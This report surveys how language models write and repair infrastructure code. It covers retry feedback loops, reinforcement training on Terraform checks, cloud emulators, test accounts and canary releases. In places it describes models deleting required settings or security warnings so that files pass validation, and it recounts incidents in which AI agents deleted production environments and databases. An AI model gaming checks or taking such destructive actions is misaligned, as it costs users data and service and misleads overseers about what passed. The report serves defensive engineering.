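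| Deployed by attempt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Average of all six models | 24.6% | 51.6% | 70.7% | 74.8% |

The models' scores were within ten percentage points of each other on the first attempt but 40 points apart by the end, so a first-attempt score is a poor predictor of how well a model can use feedback. GPT-4o gained almost nothing after the tenth attempt.

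Templates that passed cfn-lint often failed to deploy. After up to five attempts per task by Claude 3.5, every task had a template that passed cfn-lint, but only 64.9% had one that deployed.

More of the successes came after full error messages than after feedback that named only the failed stage. Part of the difference comes from the study design, which gave the models four attempts with full messages and only two without. Keeping the conversation history also helped. When Claude 3.5 saw only the latest template and error, it often reintroduced mistakes it had already corrected and needed 5.41 attempts on average instead of 4.55.

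Zhang and colleagues also report that, with human help, all six models passed 90% by the 25th attempt and the two Claude models reached 98%. Without that help, only the two Claude models passed 90%. If a template still failed after the automatic feedback, a cloud engineer wrote specific advice, such as which address range to add to a network, for up to four rounds at each stage. The engineer could consult the reference template, which contained a working answer. An engineer on a real project would not have one, so the figures with human help are closer to an upper limit than to what a team should expect.

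### How many retries are worthwhile

In Jouini's tests, retries raised GPT-4o's success rate from 70.4% to 84.4%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first retry. GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts and about 1% more on the third or fourth, and it failed all four attempts on the remaining 16%.

Of the 29 tasks that GPT-4o still failed, 21 were the Lambda and intent failures caused by the benchmark itself, and more retries with the same information could not have fixed them.

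Palavalli and Santolucito (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*. They returned errors and warnings to a model that wrote CloudFormation, and found that each round helped exponentially less than the one before until further rounds had no effect. Chauhan estimates that improvement stops after about five rounds and saw a similar pattern in repairs of existing files.

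The IaCGen results look different, because the average success rate still rose by 19 points between the fifth and tenth attempts. Much of this is due to the design of the loop, in which a template has to pass three stages and the first two messages at each stage contain almost no information. AWS may also report only one fault per deployment, as with the image ID and server size in the four-fault file. Ten attempts may therefore include only a few informative messages about any one fault.

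So it makes more sense to stop retrying when the model stops making progress than after a fixed number of attempts. If the error changes between attempts, the model may be working through a series of faults. If the same error comes back after the model has seen the full message, another identical retry is unlikely to help, and the model needs documentation or help from a person.

### What an error message leaves out

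Terraform rejects the invented argument in the four-fault file with a message that `automatic_backups` is "not expected here". The message identifies the wrong name and its location but doesn't include a correct replacement. Terraform can suggest a valid argument with a similar spelling, which helps with typos, but an invented name often has no near match.

An AWS server has no argument for automatic backups, so the user needs a separate backup plan and a rule that assigns the server to it. A model without this information can try `enable_backups`, then `backup_enabled`, and get the same error each time. Each error rules out only the name just tried, so the model can keep guessing even though no name would work.

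Retries fixed a smaller share of the small model's failures (32 of 101) than of GPT-4o's (26 of 55). Invented properties help explain the difference. They were involved in 27 (39%) of the small model's 69 remaining failures, but in only two of GPT-4o's 29. Jouini attributes the small model's invented properties to its never having learned the correct names.

Other messages are more useful. An error about a missing required argument includes the argument's name. The CloudFormation error for a missing value includes the name of the empty parameter, but the model still has to find a value, such as a login key that exists in the account. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models often handled this badly until the engineer told them to create the resource in the template instead of asking the user for it.

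A model may not fix an error even when the message nearly states the solution. For example, o3-mini kept putting extra spaces inside brackets after yamllint had reported "too many spaces inside brackets", and often stopped only when the engineer explained the correct format.

Documentation shows the model what valid code looks like, which an error message doesn't, so there is good reason to provide both. Khan and colleagues propose a stricter alternative that works like PackMonitor but limits the model to the field names in the provider's schema.

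### Deleting what the user wanted

The quickest way to get the four-fault file through validation is to delete the backup line, which removes both the error and the backups. A loop that stops at the first valid file would count this as a success.

No published study appears to count how often models delete required parts of a template to get past an error, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that only 58.8% of the final templates they sampled had all the required resources, but they didn't compare these with the first attempts, so the missing resources may never have been there. In Jouini's study, 14 files failed the intent check after GPT-4o's retries, none clearly because of a deletion. That is mildly reassuring, but 45% of the tasks involve a single resource, which leaves little to delete, and the check detects a missing setting only if one of its rules covers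 that setting. TerraProbe does show that models sometimes remove a security warning without fixing the problem behind it.

The wording of a repair prompt can increase the risk that the model deletes needed resources. In *TerraFormer*, Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that allowed the model to remove entire blocks or resources if that made `terraform plan` succeed. This was reasonable for preparing training data, because they described each file only after repairing it, so a deleted database would not appear in the description. If an engineer used the same prompt on a file that had to meet existing requirements, it would allow the model to delete resources those requirements call for.

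Khan and colleagues propose a system that turns the request into a structured list of resources, connections and requirements, and then writes the Terraform code from that list. Before testing the code, the system converts it back into a list and compares the two lists, so a missing resource would show up as a difference. The idea is sound as long as the first list is right, but the paper doesn't show how well it works, because the system's scores in the main results table are "placeholder values", according to the caption.

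A simpler version is to compare each retry with the previous file and ask a person to approve the change if any resource or setting is missing. Alsaid and colleagues also recommend that a person review every repair to a resource with high privileges, even if the repair passes every automatic check.

### Training on the results of checks

Error messages can also improve the model itself. Jana and colleagues trained two open models, the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on the results of Terraform's checks.

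They started with 279,410 Terraform configurations from GitHub and kept those for AWS. Many didn't work, so a commercial model had up to five attempts to repair each one at each stage, using the error messages. About 59% of the files that eventually reached a working plan had needed repair at that stage. The commercial model then wrote a plain-English request for each file and, where it could, policy rules to test the result. With some variations added, this produced about 152,000 training examples. The repair loops for this set and a second one, about edits to existing files, cost roughly $15,000.

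The training had two phases. In the first, the models learned to reproduce the repaired files. In the second, called reinforcement learning, they wrote their own files and received a score for each:

$$
r = \begin{cases}
1 + \dfrac{\text{policy rules passed}}{\text{all policy rules}} & \text{if the plan succeeds} \\
0.5 & \text{if only validation succeeds} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A file that has a working plan and passes three of its four rules scores 1.75. This graded score lets the model learn from partial success, whereas a pass-or-fail score would teach it little while most of its files fail.

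The results for the 14-billion-parameter model on IaC-Eval were:

| Model | Working plan | Working plan and correct intent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | 15.5% |
| After the first phase | 57.0% | 24.2% |
| After both phases | 72.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for comparison | 70.1% | 35.4% |

Jana and colleagues call the middle column "deployability", but they ran only `terraform plan`, so a file with a nonexistent image ID could count as deployable.

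On the paper's own test of edits to existing files, the trained model scored 55.1%, up from 35.5% and slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 52.0%. It also led on the paper's test of new files, but only by 18.0% to 16.9%, a difference of eight tasks out of 704. Both tests resemble the training data, which gives the trained model an advantage that the IaC-Eval results don't show.

After training, 57% of the files with a working plan on IaC-Eval still failed the intent check, down from 64% before. The faulty rules in the original benchmark probably caused some of those failures.

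The scoring formula also gives the model a small incentive to leave things out. A nearly empty file with a working plan scores at least 1, even if it passes none of the rules, while a more extensive file that validates but fails the plan scores 0.5. The rise in correct files suggests that the model generally didn't respond to this incentive, though Jana and colleagues don't report whether its files became shorter or had fewer resources.

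A trained model achieves these gains without search or retries, which makes it attractive to a company that runs a small model on its own machines. However, it only knows the schemas in its training data. When AWS adds a service or the provider renames an argument, the team has to retrain the model or add documentation to the prompt anyway, whereas a team using retrieval can update its index the same day.

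## Test environments and cloud emulators

A feedback loop that ends in a live deployment, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, needs somewhere to deploy files that may contain errors. Most teams use a test environment, which is a separate account or cluster where they deploy a change before production. A cloud emulator, which imitates the cloud on a local machine, is faster and cheaper, but it sometimes accepts requests that the real cloud would reject.

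### What a trial deployment finds

A trial deployment of the four-fault file in Paris would expose the nonexistent image and the unavailable server size. It would also expose missing permissions if it ran with the same permissions as the production deployment. A trial run with an administrator's broader permissions could miss them.

Mistakes in creation order are harder to find. Terraform works out the order from the references between resources, but one resource can need another without referring to it. The server below downloads its settings from a storage bucket when it first boots:

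```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami                  = data.aws_ami.ubuntu.id
  instance_type        = "t3.small"
  iam_instance_profile = aws_iam_instance_profile.web.name
  user_data            = file("download-settings.sh")

  depends_on = [aws_iam_role_policy.read_bucket]
}
```

The server refers to the profile that gives it an identity, but not to the policy that lets this identity read the bucket. Without the `depends_on` line, Terraform may create the server before the policy, in which case the download fails. This depends on timing, so one successful trial doesn't prove that the order is right.

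Other services start and then fail, for example because an application can't find its database password. The deployment tool may have reported success by then, so a trial should include a test of the running service, such as requesting a web page and checking the response. Only such a test, or the server's log, would reveal the missing Python package in the four-fault file.

### The sandbox behind DPIaC-Eval

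Zhang and colleagues' procedure for testing CloudFormation templates is a good model:

1. Start with an AWS account that has default quotas and no existing resources. Give the program that runs the deployments only the permissions it needs.
2. Deploy the template as a stack.
3. Check that the resources are working.
4. Delete everything, so that the next template also starts with an empty account.

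The sandbox also rejected many human-written templates that had passed a linter. While assembling their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran deployment tests on 465 public templates that had passed cfn-lint, including some of AWS's own samples. The tests eliminated 57% of them, leaving 200. Common faults included missing values, missing networks, outdated values, the wrong creation order and references to other stacks. Many of these templates had probably worked in their authors' accounts, where the resources they depended on existed.

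For model-written code, the closest figure to a catch rate is 42.7%, the share of syntactically correct templates that failed in this sandbox. No published study appears to measure how many faults pass a trial deployment and then cause problems in production.

Zhang and colleagues don't report what their deployments cost, but small tests seem to be cheap, as most of Zodiac's were. In another study, 500 runs of a software project's storage tests, each with more than 120,000 calls to Azure, cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. Large databases and servers with graphics processors cost far more. Time can be the bigger obstacle. Tarasova and colleagues chose CDK for their benchmark partly to save time, because they could test the templates it produces without deploying them.

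### Why Terraform is harder to clean up

If CloudFormation fails to create a stack, it normally rolls back and deletes whatever it had created. Terraform has no automatic rollback, so any resources created before a failure remain.

When a deployment fails partway, Terraform keeps the resources it has already created and records them in its state file. An engineer can then correct the code and continue, or run `terraform destroy` to delete everything in that record. But if an automated test crashes and loses the state file, Terraform has no record of what it created. Retries can also hide errors, because a second attempt that builds on resources left by the first may succeed even though the same code would fail in an empty account.

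For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues considered it impractical to test hundreds of Terraform files by deploying them. The Zodiac tests show that such tests are possible, at least on Azure, where deleting a resource group deletes everything in it.

Even deleting a CloudFormation stack can fail, for example if the test has left a file in a storage bucket.

### What a cloud emulator does

To use an emulator, the engineer changes the address the tool sends requests to and leaves the infrastructure code unchanged. LocalStack imitates AWS and builds on Moto, an older emulator. Azurite is Microsoft's emulator for Azure's storage services.

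Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* that when a tool requests a server, a typical emulator only records the server's name, state and location. Such an emulator never runs the start-up script, so it can't detect a missing package.

Cloud emulators can make testing safer and faster. AWS recommends LocalStack for testing Terraform partly because mistakes there can't affect live resources. Nekrasov and colleagues switched to it because IaC-Eval constantly contacted AWS, which risked accidentally creating real resources, and because limits on API calls slowed the tests. Their tests didn't include deployment, so they provide little evidence of how well LocalStack imitates it.

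Emulators also lack many cloud services and operations. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that LocalStack included 95 of more than 240 AWS services, and many of those were incomplete. Moto covered 177 of the 571 operations of EC2, AWS's server service. It covered only 5 of the 45 for Network Firewall, where it could create a firewall but not delete one.

### Where emulators and real clouds disagree

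*Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, a 2025 conference paper by Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, is the most thorough comparison of emulators with the real cloud. The researchers sent the same calls to both and compared the responses and the stored data. The tests covered 255 operations in five storage and database services, using Azurite for Azure and LocalStack for AWS. The emulator behaved differently from the cloud in 94 of the operations (37%). The emulators' developers had listed 37 of those 94 operations as fully supported.

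Mazhar and colleagues then ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulator and the real cloud. About 890 of these tests use cloud services, and 100 gave different results in the two environments.

| Kind of disagreement | Among 98 differences in single operations | Among 100 differing project tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the emulator, fails in the cloud | 35 | 96 |
| Fails on the emulator, passes in the cloud | 45 | 4 |
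| Fails on both, with different errors | 18 | Not counted |

The two columns probably differ so much because nine of the ten projects already used emulators for their automated tests. Their developers would have noticed and changed any test that failed on an emulator, but a test that wrongly passed gave them no reason to look. New infrastructure code hasn't been adjusted in this way, so a team should expect both kinds of error.

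One project, DurableTask, accounts for 79 of the 100 results, and five projects had none. Without DurableTask, about 3% of the tests gave differing results.

One of DurableTask's tests deletes an Azure storage container, which holds files, and immediately creates another with the same name. Azurite deletes the container at once, so the test passes. But Azure rejects the new container because it is still deleting the old one. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that LocalStack let a user delete a private network that still had an internet gateway, which AWS forbids.

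In about 8% of the differences, the emulator accepted a request that the cloud would have refused for lack of authorisation. An AI-written file with a faulty permission policy could therefore pass on an emulator and fail in the cloud.

Emulators can also reject code that would work on the real cloud, often because they lack a feature. Mazhar and colleagues requested a backup of a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database. AWS created the backup, but LocalStack returned an unknown-operation error. A coding agent that trusted this error might remove the backup from a file that would have worked on AWS.

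A few differences produce no error. After a request to restore a deleted storage container, Azure and Azurite both report success, but Azure brings back the old container and Azurite creates an empty one. A test can catch this only by checking the container's contents.

These results don't cover servers or networks, and the developers have since fixed some of the reported bugs. Mazhar and colleagues also left out performance, which emulators aren't designed to imitate. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), a study that used Moto in place of AWS, notes that Moto doesn't reproduce AWS's delays or its limits on how fast a customer may send requests (throttling).

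No published study appears to have deployed the same AI-written infrastructure code to both an emulator and a real account, so the share of deployment failures that an emulator would catch is unknown. Mazhar and colleagues' tool runs a test on the emulator unless the test calls an operation known to behave differently on the real cloud, in which case it runs the test there.

### Emulators generated from documentation

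People write emulators by hand from the cloud provider's documentation and struggle to keep up with new services. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that a language model do this work. The model describes each type of resource as a state machine instead of writing ordinary program code. A state machine lists the states a resource can be in, the calls that move it between them, and the conditions on those calls. For example, a call to delete a public IP address is allowed only if no network card is using it. A small handwritten program then runs these descriptions.

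The restricted format allows automatic checks, including one that flags calls that change something when they should only read information. In a planned step, the system would run the same calls on the emulator and the real cloud and correct any differences.

The researchers compared an early state-machine version, without that last step, with an emulator that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written directly as code. Over 12 sequences of calls, the state-machine version matched AWS in 11 and the directly written one in 3. The latter reported success for a call to start a server that was already running, where AWS returns an error, and it accepted a subnet smaller than AWS allows.

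Twelve sequences are too few to show how reliable such an emulator would be. The early version covered all 45 Network Firewall operations, but it may not imitate them all correctly. If a model misreads the documentation in the same way when writing both the emulator and the infrastructure code, the test will pass and the deployment will fail. Comparing the emulator with the real cloud guards against this.

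Some developers use a model instead of emulator code to generate the service's response to each call. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), the developers of two earlier simulators of this kind checked only whether the responses were plausible, not whether they matched a real service's.

### How a test account differs from production

A trial in a real account avoids the emulator's errors but still misses faults that depend on conditions in production.

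| Difference | Example of a failure that the test can hide |
|---|---|
| Data | A change replaces a database. The test database was empty, so nobody notices the loss |
| Scale | Fifty servers open more database connections than the database allows. The test used two |
| Quotas | Production is close to its limit on servers, and the test account is not |
| Permissions | An administrator ran the test, but the production pipeline has a narrower role |
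| Existing resources | A login key with the same name already exists in production |
| Region | The image or server size exists only in the test region |

A team can easily remove some of these differences by running the test in the production region with the production role. Copying production data is riskier, because the test account then holds customers' information and AI-written code can reach it. Using artificial data of a similar size avoids this risk.

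Making the environments alike can also cause failures. S3 bucket names normally have to be unique across all AWS accounts, so a file with a fixed bucket name can't be deployed to test and production at the same time. Teams usually make the name an input and run the same code in both places with different values, which leaves the production values untested.

### Services that run but not as intended

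A poor design can also succeed in a trial. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) removed the deployment files from three multi-service applications and asked GPT Codex 5.3 to write new ones from the source code. The files were Dockerfiles and a configuration for Docker Compose, a tool that starts several containers together.

The researchers then started each application and sent requests through the whole system. In a voting application, for example, a vote had to pass through a queue, a background program and a database before it appeared on the results page. Two of the three applications worked on the first build. The third worked with a newer version of the Rust programming language.

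The model also had to invent a database password, because the original was only in the removed files. The generated files set the password for both the database and the program that connects to it, and the model used the same value in both, so the connection worked.

When Grynets and colleagues compared the generated files with the developers' own, they found the same omissions each time:

| Feature of the developers' files | Generated versions that had it |
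|---|---|
| Separate networks that keep some services apart | 0 of 3 |
| Backend ports closed to the host machine | 0 of 2 |
| A production web server for the user interface | 0 of 2 |
| Separate build stages, which can keep images small | 0 of 3 |

The requests succeeded anyway, because a service can answer even if its port is open and it shares a network with other services. The source code shows which services must communicate, but it rarely shows which ones should be kept apart. The prompt also left out whether the files were for development or production, so these omissions are partly due to missing information. Grynets and colleagues propose supplying such decisions in a short specification, but they didn't test whether this helps.

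The sample is small, and all three applications are well-known public Docker examples, so the model may have seen the original files in training. The tests also ran on a laptop, so they did not cover cloud permissions or quotas. Still, the study shows that a trial deployment should include actions that ought to fail, such as connecting to the backend from outside, as well as checks that the application works.

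### Keeping the tests safe

A trial deployment runs AI-written code before anyone knows whether it is safe. The most important protection is a separate account whose credentials don't work in production. An agent that tests its own code needs permission to create and delete resources, and in a shared account it could use the wrong name and delete a resource that is in use. Temporary credentials limit the damage if the code leaks them.

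Spending needs a limit too, since an extra zero in the code can result in a request for 100 servers instead of 10. A budget alert is a weak limit because billing data can arrive hours after the money is spent. Low quotas, and a policy that forbids expensive server types, stop the request itself.

Test servers need network isolation because a start-up script may install a malicious package published under a name that the model invented. They should have no connection to production and should reach the internet only where necessary, for example through the company's mirror of approved packages. If production has the same restrictions, isolation also makes the trial more realistic, because a trial with open internet access wouldn't reveal that a package is missing from the mirror.

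Clean-up should be independent of the code under test and the agent that wrote it. A scheduled job can delete everything in the test account after a few hours, including resources that Terraform no longer tracks because its state file was lost.

An emulator avoids the cloud bill and keeps cloud credentials out of the test. LocalStack (2026) now promotes its product to users of coding agents. The agents can use it to deploy infrastructure, inject faults and generate narrow permission policies. Those policies still need a trial in a real account because emulators often skip authorisation checks. An emulator doesn't isolate the engineer's machine, so if the agent runs an install command there, a malicious package can read whatever files the agent can.

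There is little evidence about how well these safeguards work in practice. No published study appears to measure how often AI-written infrastructure code overspends in a test account or reaches systems outside it.

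## Canary releases and automatic rollback

A canary release deploys a change to a small part of production first and extends it to the rest only if measurements stay normal. The new version handles real users' requests, so it can reveal faults that depend on production's data, load or permissions, which a test account may not reproduce. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, says that some defects will always get past testing and that releasing a change everywhere at once spreads its defects to all of production. In Google's experience, new software and configuration changes trigger most incidents.

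### One server out of twenty

Suppose a website runs on 20 identical servers that together handle 100 requests a second, and a model has rewritten their start-up script. A canary release of the new script could go like this:

1. The team replaces one server with a new one that uses the new script. The new server is the canary, and the other 19 are the control.
2. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, sends the canary 5% of the traffic.
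3. For a set time, a program compares the canary's error rate and response times with the control's.
4. If they are similar, the team replaces more servers, perhaps five and then all 20, and repeats the comparison each time. If the canary does clearly worse, the load balancer sends its traffic back to the old servers.

A release tool can roll back automatically. Rollback is quick because the old servers are still running. An ordinary `terraform apply` would change all 20 servers in one run, so the team has to define the canary separately in the code or use another tool to control the release.

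If a new script makes 20% of requests fail, a full release would expose every user to that error rate. A canary that receives 5% of requests would limit the site-wide error rate to 1% (0.05 × 0.20). An increase that small would barely show on a site-wide graph, so Google recommends recording errors separately for the canary and the control.

The two groups also need to run at the same time. If a team replaces everything on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it can't tell the effect of the change from the effect of the working week starting. Blue/green deployment has this weakness because the team keeps two complete copies of a system and switches all traffic from one to the other. It is easy to reverse but needs twice the resources.

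Google advises choosing a few measurements, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect what users experience. Errors and response times are good choices for a website, while processor use often changes for unrelated reasons. Spinnaker is an open-source release tool, and its documentation page *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests that each team start with a pass mark of 95 and adjust it by experiment.

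A comparison can fail if the canary harms the control. For example, the new script might open so many connections to a shared database that all 20 servers start returning errors. The canary would then look no worse than the others, so the release tool should also stop the release if errors exceed a fixed limit, whatever the control's error rate.

### The chance of seeing a fault

If a fault affects a share $p$ of requests, each request avoids it with probability $1 - p$. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in $n$ canary requests is therefore:

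$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The canary in the example receives five requests a second. The table compares a common fault, which affects one request in 100, with a rare one, which affects one in 100,000.

| Length of canary | Requests | Chance of seeing the common fault | Chance of seeing the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 95.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 18,000 | Almost 100% | 16.5% |
| 1 day | 432,000 | Almost 100% | 98.7% |

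For a 95% chance of seeing a fault, a useful rule of thumb is that a canary needs about $3/p$ requests.

A fault can occur during a canary release without anyone recognising it. Suppose 0.1% of requests fail even without the change. In an hour, the common fault would add 180 errors to the canary's usual 18 or so, which is easy to spot. In a day, the rare fault would add four to the usual 432 or so, which is well within normal variation. The release would probably go ahead, and the fault would then cause about 86 errors a day across the site.

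When a team tests an infrastructure change on canary servers, the number of servers can matter more than the number of requests. Suppose a new startup script fails on one boot in 50 because it sometimes runs before a permission exists. Booting a single canary server has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, no matter how many requests that server then handles. When the team replaces all 20 servers, the chance of at least one failure is about 33%.

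### Faults outside the canary's reach

In the formula, $p$ is the share of the canary's own requests that the fault affects, which can differ from the share across the whole site. If the new script works in Virginia but fails in Paris, and the canary runs only in Virginia, then $p$ is zero and the chance of seeing the fault is $1 - (1 - 0)^n = 0$, however large $n$ is.

A canary can miss faults that appear only after it ends. For example, if a change installs a security certificate that expires in 30 days, a canary this week will show no fault. Google also notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour can miss them.

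A separate canary in each region catches failures specific to that region. A longer canary helps catch failures caused by daily changes in load, but waiting 30 days on every release to catch expiry failures is impractical, so a team needs to check expiry dates directly.

A canary also catches only faults that affect the metrics the team monitors. Every request would still succeed if a model deleted a backup setting to get a file through validation, or left an unnecessary port open, as Grynets and colleagues found in their generated files. Catching these faults takes an intent check or a reviewer.

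### Three configuration failures

Three large operators have reported how configuration can pass earlier checks and then fail in production. They don't attribute the failures to AI-written code, so their reports are evidence about configuration changes in general.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, the company sent Falcon a file of new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. One of the new rules used the 21st input, so Falcon read past the end of the list of supplied inputs and Windows crashed.

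The file had passed CrowdStrike's Content Validator, which expected 21 inputs because it relied on the definition. An offline schema check has the same weakness if its schema doesn't match the real system. Earlier tests and several earlier releases had also succeeded because their rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it.

CrowdStrike did not release these rule files in stages until after the incident. A canary would very probably have caught this fault, since an affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification. Ten days after the release, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

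Google Cloud released only part of a 2025 change gradually. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report. On May 29, Google began releasing new code, region by region, for the program that checks customers' requests against their quotas. The code would crash if a policy had certain blank fields, but no policy used that part of the code yet, so the release passed in every region.

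On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the program that read it crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery in one large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on. A rollback plan should therefore allow for the load that recovery creates.

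In the third case, the gradual release made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and protects them from attacks, traces its outage of November 18 to a change in database permissions that engineers were applying gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made a database query return duplicate rows. Another system used the query to build a configuration file for detecting bots, and sent the file to the whole network every few minutes.

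The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that help tell bots from people. The duplicates took it past 200, the limit for Cloudflare's traffic software, which then failed. Cloudflare's report doesn't describe any check that rejected oversized files before they went out. Cloudflare rolled out the database change gradually but sent the resulting file to every machine at once.

While only part of the database had the new permissions, some files were good and others were bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Restoring most traffic took about three hours.

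Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration changes, however, reached the whole network within seconds. After one such change caused an outage, another caused a second outage on December 5, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

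By spring 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged releases with automatic rollback to most of its internal configuration changes. Its software also now keeps using the previous file if it receives one it can't read, which would help even if a bad file reached every machine.

These cases are weak evidence of how often canaries succeed, because companies rarely publish reports on outages they prevented. Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That estimate covers all kinds of changes.

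### Changes that are hard to release gradually or undo

Canary releases work best when old and new versions can run side by side. Some infrastructure changes don't allow this, and others have effects that a rollback doesn't undo.

| Change | Problem with gradual release | Problem with rollback | A safer approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission policy for the whole account | One version applies to every request | Someone may already have copied exposed data | Try the policy on one server's role first |
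| A name record, which links a web address to a server | Other networks store copies, so the team can't fully control who uses the new record | Users may get the wrong address until the copies expire | Shorten the expiry time well before the change |
| A deletion | The resource either exists or doesn't | Recovery needs a backup, and a new resource may have a different ID | Block access first and delete later |
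| A data migration, which changes how a database stores its data | All the servers usually share one database | Old software may not be able to read the new format, and a backup lacks recent data | Add the new format beside the old one, and remove the old one later |

Restoring an earlier Terraform file doesn't recover deleted data. If the new file deleted a database, applying the old one creates an empty database with the same settings.

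*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure of this kind. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks how to reach them. Engineers wrote an automatic task to remove blocks that customers no longer wanted. The task queried an internal API for blocks awaiting deletion but left the value of `pending_delete` empty, so the API returned every block and the task began deleting them all.

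The team had tested the feature, but not with this task running by itself, and the artificial test data wasn't realistic enough to expose the mistake. The deletions happened one after another, so engineers had time to intervene. When they stopped the task after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought.

Stopping the task prevented further damage but didn't restore the deleted settings. Many customers could reconnect their addresses through Cloudflare's website, but about 300 address blocks had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore those. According to the post's timeline, they finished just over five hours after the first withdrawal.

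Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, which stops changes that happen too fast or affect too much. A limit on deletions per hour would also be useful for AI agents, because it doesn't require knowing why the deletions are happening.

### Production failures involving AI

The best-known reports of AI-related production failures involve agents taking destructive actions with permissions they already had, rather than faulty infrastructure code.

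The most disputed case concerns Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to a Financial Times report from February 2026, summarised by The Standard, engineers let Kiro change an AWS system in December 2025. The tool reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to the system for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

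Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. It also said it had introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

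The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, and an agent can delete production resources only if its permissions allow it, so both the agent's decision and the excessive permissions could have contributed. Neither account describes a faulty infrastructure file, so the case is better evidence about access control than about the quality of generated code.

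In March 2026, Amazon responded to further reporting about outages, this time in its online shop. It said that one incident involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or affected AWS. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a commentary on both replies, Quinn (2026) describes Amazon's communications as having shifted from informing to "coping".

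Two other reports involve databases. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, erased a company's database in nine seconds. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the dangers of unrestricted permissions.

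A canary release would have helped little in either case, because nine seconds is too short for a comparison and a single database has no control group. Separate test credentials and a deletion lock that only a person can remove offer stronger protection.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect companies' data from AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The count can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents worked in production without causing damage.

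None of these reports clearly documents an outage in which AI-written infrastructure code passed its checks and failed after deployment. Such outages may well have happened without being identified, because someone writing an ordinary incident report has no particular reason to record whether AI wrote the code.

### Canaries for AI-written changes

Some companies see canaries as a safeguard for AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for more than 80% of its service releases. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human review. But they expect companies to need lighter checks as models write more code.

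The 80% figure measures how widely the company uses canaries, not how many faults they catch. Neither it nor Waze's estimate separates AI-written changes from others, so neither can show what share of faults in AI-written infrastructure code a canary would stop.

More code could also leave less time for each canary. Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements. If each takes two hours, a team can run at most 12 a day. A team whose agents produce 50 changes a day has to either shorten the canaries, which makes rare faults harder to detect, or combine several changes in one release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

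In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases for the system that runs customers' programs, often with several in progress at once. It limits the risk by dividing customers into groups that run on separate copies of the system, so a bad release should affect only a small share of free customers before it is automatically rolled back.
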